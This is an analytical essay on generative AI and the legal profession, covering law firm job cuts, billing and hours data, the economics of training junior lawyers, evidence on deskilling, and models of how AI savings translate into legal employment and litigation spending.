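Clifford Chance, one of the largest international law firms, announced job cuts in 2025 and cited its growing use of AI. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, which attributes this to the Financial Times, doesn't give the number or type of jobs cut. The firm's explanation is plausible if it cut lawyers whose work its AI tools now do. If it cut office staff, the reason may be AI in accounting or human resources, or ordinary cost-cutting, and the case has little bearing on junior lawyers.

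A shortage of work is a less likely reason. *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms* (Rose, 2026) reports, from a survey by the accounting firm PwC, that Britain's hundred largest law firms were still growing in October 2026 and that the top ten were widening their lead over the rest. But a growing firm can still cut jobs to raise its profits, and technology is a more acceptable reason to give.

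The Australian firm MinterEllison was more specific, naming AI as a reason for cutting its 2025–26 graduate intake from more than 100 to 72, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). Other Australian firms have blamed seasonal variation or too much hiring after the pandemic. LawFuel treats these as excuses, but the second is worth checking, because American firms hired 9,247 graduates in 2021 and never came near that number again, for reasons unrelated to AI. If MinterEllison took about 75 graduates a year before the pandemic, 72 is a return to normal, but if it took 100, its explanation looks much stronger.

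The British figures for paralegals are larger. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that GenieAI, a company that sells legal AI, analyzed listings on three job sites. Paralegal vacancies on one of them, Adzuna, were 61% lower in mid-2026 than in August 2023. Over the latest year they fell about 21% on all three sites, while vacancies across the British economy fell 7.1%. Meanwhile, the number of practicing solicitors in England and Wales rose 3.1% to a record 176,440.

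GenieAI concludes that AI is displacing people at the bottom of the profession. It profits if law firms believe that, and its own numbers support that conclusion less well than they seem to. If vacancies fell 21% in the latest year and 61% overall, they must have fallen about 51% between August 2023 and mid-2025, or more than 30% a year. The decline was therefore faster when the tools were worse and fewer lawyers used them.

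Listings for legal secretaries followed the opposite pattern. They were down 41% since 2023, and nearly all of that fall came in the latest year, when they dropped 37%. That timing fits AI as a cause better, but it would also fit anything else that changed for British employers that year.

A comparison between countries gives another reason for doubt. Bloomberg Law reports that legal job postings in London fell between 2022 and 2026, also according to Adzuna, while the United States had more legal services jobs in May 2026 than in May 2022. Firms in both countries can buy the same AI tools, so something specific to Britain probably explains part of the difference. The two measures also aren't quite comparable, because postings count new vacancies and can fall a long way while employment holds steady, for instance when fewer people leave their jobs.

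### Hours and rates

In Thomson Reuters' index, demand means firms' billable hours, productivity means hours per lawyer, and worked rates are the hourly rates for that work. The table gives year-over-year changes from the *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025) and the next two editions, *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). The number of lawyers equals hours divided by hours per lawyer, so its growth can be calculated from the changes in demand and productivity.

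| Quarter | Hours | Hours per lawyer | Lawyers (implied) | Hourly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | +3.9% | +0.4% | +3.5% | +7.4% |
| Fourth, 2025 | +3.3% | +0.4% | +2.9% | +7.1% |
| First, 2026 | +2.7% | −0.4% | +3.1% | +7.0% |

Thomson Reuters reports that, as of the second quarter of 2026, demand for law firms' work was on pace for its strongest year since 2021. Its measure of hours per lawyer has hardly changed, so if AI is saving lawyers time, firms are filling that time with other work.

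How much more work firms are completing depends on how many hours AI saves on each matter, which nobody has measured. If AI has cut the hours a typical matter takes by 5%, the 3% rise in total hours means firms are completing about 8% more work than a year before. With rates up 7%, the price of each matter has risen by less than 2%. If AI has saved nothing, the volume of work is up 3% and clients are paying 7% more for the same job, but the index would be the same.

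Billing rates have been climbing steeply since 2021, so AI cannot have started the rise. Thomson Reuters found that the hundred highest-revenue firms raised theirs by 9.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) reports that large firms' revenue was 12.4% higher in the first half of the year than a year earlier, and attributes the growth to record rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) adds that AI-related work contributed to demand and that clients were slower to pay.

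Politics may explain more of the growth than AI does. *Thomson Reuters' State of the US Legal Market report* (2026), a summary of the company's yearly study with Georgetown Law, describes 2025 as the best year for demand since the financial crisis and attributes the growth to geopolitical instability. Companies need lawyers when the rules they work under keep changing. Such a surge could easily hide a loss of hours to AI until the surge ended.

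*2026 State of the U.S. Legal Market* also reported signs that growth would slow by the middle of 2026 and that demand might even shrink. Instead, the second quarter was stronger than the first. Thomson Reuters could not predict the market six months ahead, even with better data than almost anyone else.

### Who gets the work

Bryce Engelland, an analyst at Thomson Reuters, told Sloan that companies were still moving matters to less expensive firms in late 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, hours per lawyer were rising at the two hundred highest-revenue firms and falling at midsized ones. The work may have been moving back to the larger firms, or midsized firms may have hired lawyers faster than their work grew.

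Some companies also cut the number of law firms they use. The Thomson Reuters index is a poor measure of this because its data come from firms. If a company drops ten of its twenty firms and gives all its work to the other ten, total hours don't change. The widening gap between Britain's top ten firms and the rest is consistent with clients concentrating their work, but mergers or differences in practice areas could also explain it.

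Such an index leaves out people who go to court without a lawyer, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison of federal cases suggests that AI has made self-representation more common. Not all of these cases are work lost to the profession, because many of the people involved could never have afforded a lawyer. Their cases can also create work for lawyers, since the opposing side usually has the money to hire one. When a tenant or former employee drafts a complaint with a chatbot, the landlord's or employer's lawyer has to answer it, and if AI makes such complaints longer or more frequent, it adds to lawyers' billable hours. Large firms do little of this work, so the effect would be greatest at smaller ones.

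### What firms expect

In December 2025, Citi, a bank with many law firm clients, and Hildebrandt Consulting published the results of a survey of 195 American and British firms and a separate study of 55 large ones. Law360 Pulse's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says* summarizes them. A quarter of firms expected AI to change their leverage by 2027, and 63% expected a change by 2035. A year earlier, 91% had expected no change by 2026, and 43% had expected one within a decade. Thirty-five percent of the firms also expected to change their billable hour models within two years.

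Firms changed their expectations while measured leverage was rising to a record. Those answers therefore reflect what partners think the tools will do, and perhaps what they hear from each other and from vendors, more than any change in staffing so far. Citi and Hildebrandt expect firms to move toward fewer junior associates and more senior lawyers, with technology doing the repetitive work.

Their best evidence for this is firms' plans for the next two years. Among large firms, 86% planned to have more associates by the end of 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes. The other 65% includes firms that planned to keep their classes the same size, so the figure does not mean that most firms planned to hire fewer graduates.

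A firm can employ more associates without hiring more graduates if it keeps them longer. SurePoint found that only about half of the graduates who joined the 200 highest-revenue firms between 2015 and 2022 stayed for three years. A firm that hires 100 graduates a year and keeps 62 of them for three years, instead of 52, has about a fifth more associates at that stage. A firm can also hire from its competitors, but large firms cannot all grow by taking associates from one another. If most large firms carry out their plans and few of them hire more graduates, they will have to hire associates from smaller firms, government and companies, or keep associates who would otherwise have left.

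## How junior lawyers learn, from the library to generative AI

American law has no formal system for training new graduates. Firms expect experienced lawyers to teach them, but *Advocating for Apprenticeship*, from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, reports that this teaching is almost always informal and follows no common standard. Juniors learned mostly by doing routine work that clients paid for. Each time software or cheaper labor took over some of that work, juniors lost practice and firms lost the income that had paid for their training. When a firm hires an experienced associate from a rival, another firm has already paid to train her.

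### Research on paper and on a screen

A junior lawyer in a firm's library did research for memos and checked citations. For each case in a partner's brief, she confirmed that it existed, that it supported the point, and that no later court had overruled it. Both jobs required reading many opinions, including some that proved useless. Lexis and Westlaw made it faster to find cases and check citations, but not to read the opinions.

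Research remained a large part of a new lawyer's work. Deane Law Library's *Legal Research and New Attorneys Survey* (2013) describes a survey of 190 new lawyers, who spent more than 30% of their time on it. Remus and Levy found far less research in companies' legal bills, partly because the survey included lawyers at small firms and partly because partners don't bill all research as research. Junior lawyers probably did more research than clients paid for.

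Some older lawyers thought databases had made juniors careless. In Carlton Fields' *Legal Research*, a lawyer at the firm describes asking associates for copies of the cases they cited. Some of the cases supported the client but contained damaging language two pages later. This shows that juniors skipped pages, but not that databases were the reason, since a careless reader could make the same mistake with a book.

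Krieger and Kuh (2014), in *Accessing Law*, directly compared print and electronic research by giving 20 second- and third-year law students a problem that no single case or line of cases could answer. Ten worked at a computer and ten in a library with only printed sources. Krieger reports in *The Challenges of Using Electronic Resources to Solve Ill-Structured Legal Problems* that secondary sources, such as treatises that explain a whole area of law, made up 88% of what the print group consulted and 22% of what the computer group did. The print group framed 62% of its searches around legal concepts, compared with 22% for the computer group, which mostly searched for facts. The print group also browsed more, and one member remarked that with books "you see how many areas there are".

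Krieger concludes that students at a computer looked for one case on point and missed the wider legal picture. The computer group also spent more time on tort and the print group on property, which gives some support to Kuh's earlier prediction that the medium affects which legal theories lawyers choose. But the legal concepts in the students' final answers differed less. The problem had no clearly correct answer, so Krieger and Kuh did not grade the students' work, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the print group did better.

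Practicing lawyers gave new graduates fair marks. *A Study of Attorneys' Legal Research Practices and Opinions of New Associates' Research Skills* (Mart, Nevers and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 603 lawyers in 2012, and between 202 and 255 of them rated recent graduates on each of these skills.

| Skill | Adequate or better | Moderately or very good |
|---|---|---|
| Researching case law | 93% | 64% |
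| Researching statutes | 88% | 56% |
| Choosing search terms | 87% | 41% |
| Planning the research | 80% | 34% |
| Judging which cases are relevant | 80% | 38% |
| Using secondary sources | 74% | 30% |
| Researching regulations | 71% | 33% |
| Researching agencies' decisions | 56% | 24% |

Graduates did best at finding cases, which databases had made easy, and worse at using secondary sources, which Krieger and Kuh's computer group also neglected. There is no earlier survey to compare these results with, so the graduates of 1970 may have been just as weak. Mart and colleagues also recruited respondents largely through their own law schools' alumni and teachers, who may judge graduates more kindly than other lawyers do.

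Lihosit (2009), in *Research in the Wild*, argued that fears about computer research were exaggerated. She agreed that West's digest was losing its influence, but did not expect this to restructure the legal system. She based her account of how lawyers do research on her own study of practicing lawyers and law firm librarians. American lawyers had always had some form of apprenticeship, and if juniors learn the craft from colleagues, a change in the index they use matters less.

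Mart and colleagues' survey partly supports her. About 35% of lawyers frequently or very frequently started their research by asking a colleague, and newer lawyers tended to do so more than experienced ones. Only 19% used a digest or its online equivalent that often to find a topic, while 72% followed the citations in the cases they read. But 36% rarely or never started by asking a colleague, and solo practitioners have no colleague in the office to ask. More than half of solo practitioners never started from their office's earlier work, compared with fewer than 9% of lawyers in every larger size of office.

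### What document review taught

Reading a client's files taught a junior lawyer how the business worked and what a damaging email looked like, and gave her practice in deciding which letters were privileged. Most of these lessons came early. A junior who read 50 documents an hour had read 5,000 after a hundred hours, and the next 5,000 probably taught her much less.

Contract lawyers provide a rough test of how much lawyers learn from document review alone. Some did it for years, but Brooks found that they often struggled to leave temporary work. If the review had made them good lawyers, firms should have been eager to hire them. Firms may have held their law schools or résumés against them, but the finding also fits Lihosit's emphasis on apprenticeship. Associates who reviewed documents had a partner who corrected them and gave them their next assignment, which contract lawyers usually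 lacked.

When firms gave document review to contract lawyers, associates may have lost few lessons from the documents themselves, but they lost a reason to be on the case. With predictive coding, senior lawyers then took over the most instructive part of the job, deciding which documents were relevant, as in *Da Silva Moore*.

### Who paid for the training

Fees for document review and research had also paid juniors' salaries. JD Journal reports that firms charged $200 to $300 an hour for new lawyers to do research, proofread, and pull papers out of boxes. At $250 an hour, 640 hours of such work covered a starting salary of $160,000.

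In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, who with Hubbard had measured how partners delegate, explains why this mattered. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that an employee can take to a rival. Law firms solved the problem by billing clients for juniors' work while they learned, which recovered the firm's costs before the juniors left. Garicano gives the example of a first-year associate billed at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. The client paid for the training, and the associate accepted dull work and long hours in return.

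Some clients eventually objected to paying for new lawyers' work. In September 2011, the Association of Corporate Counsel surveyed companies' legal departments for the Wall Street Journal, and 366 answered. ABA Journal's *20% of Legal Departments Won't Pay for Work by New Associates* reports that more than 20% said they refused to pay for first- and second-year lawyers "at least in some matters", a qualification that later accounts often omit. Almost half of those that refused had adopted the policy in the previous two years.

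Law Department Management Blog's *Metrics on prevalence among law departments of refusal to pay for newbies* reports a larger number from a survey of law firms that December, 54% of which had clients who would not pay for first- and second-year associates. But a firm counts toward the 54% if even one of its clients refuses. If each client had an independent 20% chance of refusing, a firm with ten clients would have an 89% chance of at least one refusal. The blog had noted since 2005 that some general counsel disliked paying for first-year lawyers, so the objections began before the financial crisis and well before classification software was common.

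A junior associate could become unprofitable if clients refused to pay for a small share of her hours. In NALP's teaching example, a firm collects $255 for each hour an associate bills and makes a profit of $49,000 a year on her work. If clients refuse to pay for 192 of her 1,800 hours, that profit disappears.

Some firms tried to separate training from billing. *The Sorcerer's Apprenticeship* (Abbott, 2009) describes a few that turned new lawyers' first year or two into an apprenticeship. Abbott praised them but doubted that most firms could do the same under the existing system of legal education and practice. R. Bruce McLean, chairman of the law firm Akin Gump, said in 2011 that the answer might be a new way of billing or intensive training like that in Britain. Most firms kept hiring graduates and billing for them where clients allowed it.

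### When a firm still trains

Generative AI threatens the exchange of work for training because it can do much of the work that juniors used to offer. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model when a senior professional would still take on a beginner.

In their model, the beginner has no money and the senior can't rely on a promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for training. The senior teaches her a little at a time, because she could leave as soon as she had learned everything. She stays as long as the lessons still to come are worth more to her than leaving.

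A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Let y(t) be the yearly value of her work at time t, above a basic salary that she could earn anywhere. Training lasts T years, and her work is then worth Y a year. She discounts future income at a rate r. If she left at time t, she would earn y(t) a year from then on. If she stays, she earns nothing extra until T and then Y a year. She stays as long as

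y(t) ≤ Y × e^(−r(T − t))

The senior wants her work to be as valuable as possible, so he teaches her up to this limit at every moment. His total gain, discounted to the start, is then

T × Y × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. If r is 20% a year, training lasts five years. At the start, her work is worth Y/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 37% of its final value.

AI does work below a certain level almost for free, so that work has no value, and the senior must bring the beginner above that level before she is any use to him. Let F be the value of her work when she knows just enough to do better than AI. If Y/F is greater than e, she would have started above that level anyway, and the length of training does not change. If Y/F is smaller than e, the senior has less left to teach, and training lasts only ln(Y/F)/r years.

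| | Floor F | Trained lawyer Y | Y/F | Years of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | none | $300,000 | | 5.0 | $552,000 |
| AI does simple work | $200,000 | $300,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 | $405,000 |
| AI does most junior work | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | $228,000 |
| AI also helps trained lawyers | $200,000 | $450,000 | 2.25 | 4.1 | $811,000 |
| AI helps trained lawyers greatly | $200,000 | $600,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 | $1,104,000 |

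*Invented values, with r at 20% a year. The gain is before the cost of recruiting and teaching.*

If recruiting and teaching cost $300,000, the firm would still train when AI does only simple work, but not when it does most junior work. In the fourth row, AI has removed as much junior work as in the second row, but the senior gains more than before AI because a trained lawyer has become much more valuable. A ratio above e guarantees that training pays at least as well as it did before AI, but training can also pay that well when the ratio is below e, as it is in the fourth row.

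In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo described the two effects as a race between the floor and the ceiling of what a trainee can do. In the article's law firm example, associates start on more advanced work and finish training sooner, so they bring the partners less over the whole training period.

Nobody seems to know the ratio for law, and it depends on what one compares. The 2025 version of *Training in the Age of AI* divided the value of a trained graduate using AI by what AI produces alone. The revised version, whose measure the table uses, divides it by the output of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. The model also gives the senior complete control over how fast a beginner learns. A law firm has less control, since associates also learn from one another and from opposing lawyers.

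### Why one firm's saving can cost the profession

Suppose ten firms each train ten associates a year, at a net cost of $200,000 each. A firm that stops saves $2 million a year and can hire trained associates from the other nine. The number of newly trained lawyers falls from 100 to 90 a year, and the shortage raises salaries a little for all ten firms, so the firm that stopped bears only a tenth of the increase. Every firm has the same incentive, and if all of them stop, there will be no trained associates to hire in five years.

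Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes a loss that can occur even if every beginner keeps a job. He studies tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people can't write down and can learn only by working alongside someone who has it. In his model, each expert needs a fixed number of beginners for the tasks that machines can't do, and a beginner who works for an expert becomes as skilled as that expert.

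Suppose there are twelve experts, with skill levels from 1 to 12, and twelve beginners who each reach the level of the expert they work for. If each expert needs three beginners, only the best four experts can run a practice, because the others can't hire anyone profitably. The next generation then has three people at each of the levels 12, 11, 10 and 9, an average of 10.5. If software takes over a third of the beginners' work, each expert needs only two. Six experts can then practice, and output rises at first. But the beginners now learn from experts at levels 12 down to 7, so their average is only 9.5, and they later teach the next generation at that lower level.

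In Ide's model, beginners would pay to keep places with the best experts, but they can't borrow against their future earnings and their wages can't go below zero. They can pay only with their labor, which software has just made less valuable. The best experts don't count the future income that their former trainees would have earned, or passed on to trainees of their own, so they cut more places than is good for the economy as a whole.

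Software can also have the opposite effect. If it reduces the time an expert spends supervising, she may take on twice as many matters. In the example, each expert would then need four beginners, so the best three experts would train everyone and the next generation's average would be 11.

Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss better than the gain, but that evidence is mainly weaker employment of juniors in exposed occupations and anecdotes about graduates going to smaller firms. NALP found that American law firms with more than 500 lawyers took 34% of the graduates who entered private practice in 2024 and 33% in 2025. A one-point change is too small to show that graduates are losing access to the best mentors, and large firms are only a rough proxy for those mentors. The record ratio of associates' hours to partners' hours at large firms looks more like Ide's opposite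 case, in which each partner directs more people, although many of those associates are not beginners.

Ide's assumption that people learn from those they work beside has better support. He cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company that closed offices and later ordered staff back. Younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to be hired away.

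Both models imply remedies, and someone has to pay for each. Trainees could accept lower pay for longer, but this is hard on them and works only if they can't quit. Governments could subsidize training. Garicano cites Singapore, which refunds employers up to 90% of wages for certified training. Competing firms could share the cost of a joint program. Rayo prefers better education, since a graduate who can already do more than AI can on its own is useful from the first day.

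### Whether people learn less with AI

The trials with law students in Minnesota and Michigan compared work done with and without AI. Learning is a separate question, because it depends on what students can later do without the tool. The most direct evidence on learning comes from other fields and is conflicting.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI to help spot adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients examined without AI, down from 28.4% before. These doctors already had the skill and seem to have lost some of it, although a change in the patients between the two periods could explain part of the drop.

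Beginners who use generative AI may never acquire some skills, a risk that medical educators call "never-skilling". This is harder to detect than the loss of a skill because beginners have no earlier performance to compare with. A law firm would have to compare its juniors with earlier ones, or with juniors at firms that use generative AI less.

In a trial described in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), however, students taught by a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning classroom. The tutor had students complete each step of the reasoning themselves and did not give them the answer. The researchers tested the students right after the lessons, so a later test without the tutor might have shown a smaller gain or none.

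The two results are compatible if what matters is who does the thinking. The colonoscopy software pointed to growths that the doctor would otherwise have had to find, while the tutor left the work to the student. Legal research tools are mostly built like the colonoscopy software, since they return a finished answer with citations. A junior could still use one as a tutor by writing her own memo first and then asking the tool what she missed, but time pressure and the firm's billing targets discourage this.

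Checking the tool's answers may teach something too. A junior who checks whether ten cited cases support an answer has to read them, much as in the old cite-checking. But she would read only the cases that the tool cited, and she may not know enough law to notice a missing one. Garicano calls the level of skill at which a person can supervise AI the "supervision threshold", which juniors used to reach through routine work. He argues that people below it compete with AI because they can't reliably correct it.

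### Paid hours for learning AI

Ropes & Gray, a firm of more than 1,500 lawyers, started a program called TrAIlblazers in late 2025. First-year associates may count up to 400 hours of AI training and experiments toward the 1,900 billable hours the firm requires, about a fifth of the total, according to Above the Law's *The Grace to Dabble* (2025). Above the Law also describes AI training for associates at Latham & Watkins, another large firm, and credits both firms with giving up billable time.

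At $600 an hour, 400 hours are worth $240,000 for each associate who uses them all. The cost to the firm is lower if clients would have refused to pay for some of those hours, so clients' objections to first-year lawyers make this kind of training cheaper to offer.

Ropes & Gray's *Amy Ross and Megan Baca Discuss How AI Is Changing Law Firm Training Strategies* (2025) mentions a hackathon in which lawyers who handle intellectual property deals tested the firm's AI tools. By July 2026 the firm was also running the TrAIlblazer Cup, a competition in which 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built AI tools for real legal tasks (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said that giving full billable credit put the competition "on the same page as all the other work" the associates did.

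The program pays juniors to practice, as clients used to, but they practice something different. A junior who builds a tool for reviewing loan agreements has to learn what a reviewer looks for, so she may learn some law. But she may mostly learn how to write instructions for a model, a skill that could quickly become outdated.

The firm and Above the Law give figures for hours and teams but not for what associates learned. BTI Consulting surveyed associates about the 400 hours and reports that they love the idea, but that doesn't show they learned more either. The firm could better measure learning by giving first-years the same research problem, without AI, at the start and end of the year and having partners grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Associates choose how many of the 400 hours to use, so the keenest might improve most even if the training did nothing. To account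 for this, the firm would need to assign the hours at random or start the program in some offices before others.

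## Which parts of the earlier transition carry over to generative AI

Firms will pay to train beginners only if they expect to need experienced lawyers later. That need depends partly on whether generative AI affects legal work the way research databases and discovery software did, and people who know the history draw opposite conclusions from it.

Optimists point out that law has grown through every tool that people expected to shrink it. Dorna Moini, a former lawyer who runs Gavel, which sells legal software and an AI assistant, counts 114,000 American lawyers in 1900 and 1.37 million today. The typewriter, the word processor, Lexis and Westlaw, discovery software and document templates all arrived in between. She argues that each tool made legal work cheaper, so more clients could afford it and more problems became worth a lawyer's time. Remus and Levy cite an estimate that more than three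 quarters of Americans' civil legal needs still go unmet.

Pessimists accept the growth figures but deny that they test whether automation reduces the number of lawyers. Moini links the word processor to a 76% rise in the number of lawyers during the 1970s, but most of that decade passed before firms had the machines, and hardly any lawyers had Lexis. Research and document review together made up only 4.6% of the hours in Remus and Levy's data on the largest firms. Software that removed all of that work would have offset less than two years of growth at the 3% a year that large firms have seen recently. Generative AI can help with most of a lawyer's desk work, so the earlier growth is weak evidence about its effects.

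The table compares the three kinds of tool on the features that matter to this dispute.

| Feature | Research databases | Discovery software | Generative AI | Does the history carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of billed hours within reach | 0.5%, more with unbilled time | 4% | About 55% | No |
| The tool creates new work | Yes: more opinions to read | Unclear: documents multiplied for other reasons | Yes, but AI can also read the extra text | Partly |
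| Opposing sides spend the savings | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, at every stage of a case | Yes |
| A lawyer must answer for the result | Yes | Yes, by checking samples | Yes, by checking each source | Yes |
| Hourly billing discourages use | Yes | Yes | Less, since clients expect firms to use it | Partly |
| Speed of adoption | Over 25 years to reach solo lawyers | Classification software rare before 2012 | About two years at large firms | No |
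| Clients can use it without a lawyer | Rarely | No | Yes, within legal limits | No |

### Work that was supposed to be out of reach

The 55% covers tasks that consist mostly of reading, analyzing and writing: legal analysis, legal writing, drafting, document review, case administration, due diligence and research. Remus and Levy expected computers to do much less of this work. They reasoned that software could take over a task only if someone could express it as instructions, either written by hand or estimated from examples, and that software trained on examples would fail in situations unlike them. "Unstructured" work therefore seemed safe from automation. Legal writing was a prominent example because the same precedent can support two opposite arguments.

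The tools of 2017 fit this reasoning. Ross Intelligence, a research service, concentrated on bankruptcy law. To build such a system, experts had to split legal documents into passages and attach practice questions to each. Software that reviewed contracts before a takeover could find the kinds of clauses its makers had anticipated, but not unexpected problems.

Generative models don't need that preparation. In the trailer example, the client described broken compressors in plain words, and the model identified a finance lease even though no one had labeled passages on Virginia's leasing law. In 2023, GPT-4 helped law students draft a federal complaint faster. Work Shift's *Could AI Open Up the Legal Profession?* describes a New Zealand experiment in which language models reviewed contracts as accurately as junior lawyers, in minutes and sometimes for pennies.

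Remus and Levy's view of human contact has held up better. They argued that computers could not persuade a reluctant client to sign a will, win a defendant's trust or read a witness's face. Interviews, advice, negotiation, court work and other communication make up about 44% of billed hours, and no published study seems to have tested AI on these tasks. AI could do some of this work too, because the court appearances category includes preparation. Remus and Levy also warned that projecting existing technology forward could make them miss a radical innovation, and it did.

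### Why a narrow tool and a broad one differ

The share of work within reach matters because a tool that does a little of a job can have the opposite effect from one that does most of it. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and ask how much technology improves in each one. Leaving out its effects on the wider economy, their result has the form

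change in employment ≈ −a × m + c × C

Here m is the average improvement across tasks, and C is the variance, which measures how unevenly the improvement is spread. The first term is negative because machines replace labor. The second is positive because workers move their time to the tasks that machines can't do, and so become more productive. Automatic switching eliminated telephone operators' jobs because it could do nearly all of their tasks, whereas software that fills in expense reports gives an academic economist more time for research.

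Suppose a tool improves a share p of equally important tasks by one unit and does not change the rest. Then m = p and C = p × (1 − p). The table uses invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.3 for c.

| Share of tasks improved | m | C | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 | +0.4% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.8% |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.25 | −3.6% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | −20% |

The average keeps rising as the tool improves more tasks, while the unevenness peaks when it improves half of them. Past that point, people have less and less other work to move to. If a were larger than c, even a tool that improves only a few tasks would eliminate some jobs.

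Schmidt and colleagues tested this on American occupations from 1850 to 2020 by matching patent text to descriptions of what each occupation did in each decade. Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with exposure one standard deviation more concentrated grew 6 or 7 points more. The benefit of concentration is less certain than the loss from higher average exposure, because the estimated benefit shrank sharply once they accounted for how manual or cognitive each job was.

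The results for cognitive tasks across occupations are less encouraging for lawyers than their own profession's growth. From 1910 to 1970, occupations grew faster when new technology affected their cognitive tasks, but from 1960 to 2020 they grew more slowly when it did.

Schmidt and colleagues also used the model to project the effects of AI. They assumed that AI takes over cognitive tasks that need little experience, and that its price falls 14% a year, as computer hardware's did between 1984 and 2015. Under these assumptions, demand for highly educated occupations falls 0.65% a year relative to the least educated, or about 6% over a decade. The 14% figure already looks far too low, given how quickly models became cheaper on legal tests during 2026, but this matters little while a lawyer's checking time costs far more than the model. The projection compares occupations only with one another,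 so the number of lawyers could grow even if relative demand for them falls.

### The 13% estimate with measured savings

Remus and Levy estimated that software would reduce lawyers' hours by 13%, using savings taken from a bank and from medical practices. The next table replaces their assumptions with trial results wherever a trial tested something similar.

The "first trial" column uses the GPT-4 results: the client memo for legal analysis, the complaint for legal writing, the contract for drafting and the handbook section for research. The "best legal result" column applies the largest saving from the later trial, 37%, to all four tasks. For due diligence, the two columns use the average and largest savings that Worledge and colleagues measured in court files. The last column comes from outside law. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial in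 which graduate students wrote professional memos 64.5% faster with ChatGPT, and their average grade rose from B+ to A.

| Task | Share of hours | Assumed in 2017 | First trial | Best legal result | Memo trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 19% | 12% | 37% | 64.5% |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | 5% | 24% | 37% | 64.5% |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | 19% | 32% | 37% | 64.5% |
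| Legal research | 0.5% | 19% | 21% | 37% | 64.5% |
| Due diligence | 2.0% | 19% | 26% | 34% | 34% |
| Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Case administration | 3.7% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Everything else | 44.6% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **All hours** | | **13.8%** | **14.8%** | **23.9%** | **36.4%** |

*The last three rows of tasks keep the 2017 assumptions.*

GPT-4 barely changes the total because it saved more time on writing than Remus and Levy assumed, but less on analysis. The later columns depend mostly on analysis, which contributes 10.5 of the 23.9 points. Reaching 40% would require the memo trial's saving on all four writing and analysis tasks, plus a saving of about 13% on interviews, negotiation and court work. No legal trial has measured savings that large.

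These illustrations could be wrong in either direction. The students worked alone, so the results leave out the time a supervisor would spend checking their work. The 37% comes from one task and one tool, and legal strategy may not speed up as much. But the tools in these trials date from 2023 and 2024, and the models have improved greatly since.

With the best legal result, lawyers at every level would save similar shares of their time: 25.5% for associates in their first two years, 24.4% for other associates and 22.1% for partners. Associates' hours per partner hour would fall only from 2.13 to 2.05. This may be one reason lawyers' use of AI has not shown up in large firms' demand leverage. But the calculation assumes that everyone keeps the same tasks. If a partner drafts a memo herself with AI instead of assigning it to an associate, the associate loses all the hours it would have taken.

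If lawyers save a share s of the time each piece of work takes, the amount of work must grow by s / (1 − s) to keep their hours constant.

| Time saved | Growth in work needed | Per year, over five years | Per year, over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 15% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 24% | 32% | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| 40% | 67% | 10.8% | 18.6% |

If the price of legal work also fell by 40%, a client who bought 67% more of it would spend about as much as before. Growth of 2.8% a year is ordinary for a strong market but not guaranteed. Remus and Levy cite Commerce Department data showing that the inflation-adjusted value of legal services shrank 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2013. To offset a 40% saving within five years, the amount of legal work would have to grow more than three times as fast as large firms' hours have recently grown, although those hours already reflect whatever time AI has saved.

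### Routine filings and contested cases

Remus and Levy distinguish routine legal work from adversarial work. In routine work, which they call "pro forma", a fixed amount of effort covers situations that lawyers can foresee, such as incorporating a business or writing a will, so saving time reduces hours. In adversarial work, each side's effort depends on the other's, and both may spend the time they save on extra work on new arguments.

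A standard economic model of contests shows how this could use up the whole saving. Two sides fight over an amount V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of all the legal work done. One side does x units of work, the other does y, and a unit costs c. The first side's expected gain is

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

If V is the amount at stake and c is the cost of a unit of work, each side does V / (4c) units and spends V / 4 when both choose their best response. In a $1 million case, each spends $250,000, whatever c is. If AI cuts the cost of a unit by 40% for both sides, each does 67% more work, spends the same and still has an even chance of winning. If only one side has AI, it wins 62.5% of the time and both spend about $234,000. Each side therefore has a strong reason to adopt AI, although neither is better off once both have it.

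Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, expect this kind of arms race and cite discovery as the precedent. One side can demand too many documents, and the other can bury the useful ones under thousands of useless ones. One litigant printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them unpleasant to read. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that parties handed over more than a thousand pages for every page they used at trial.

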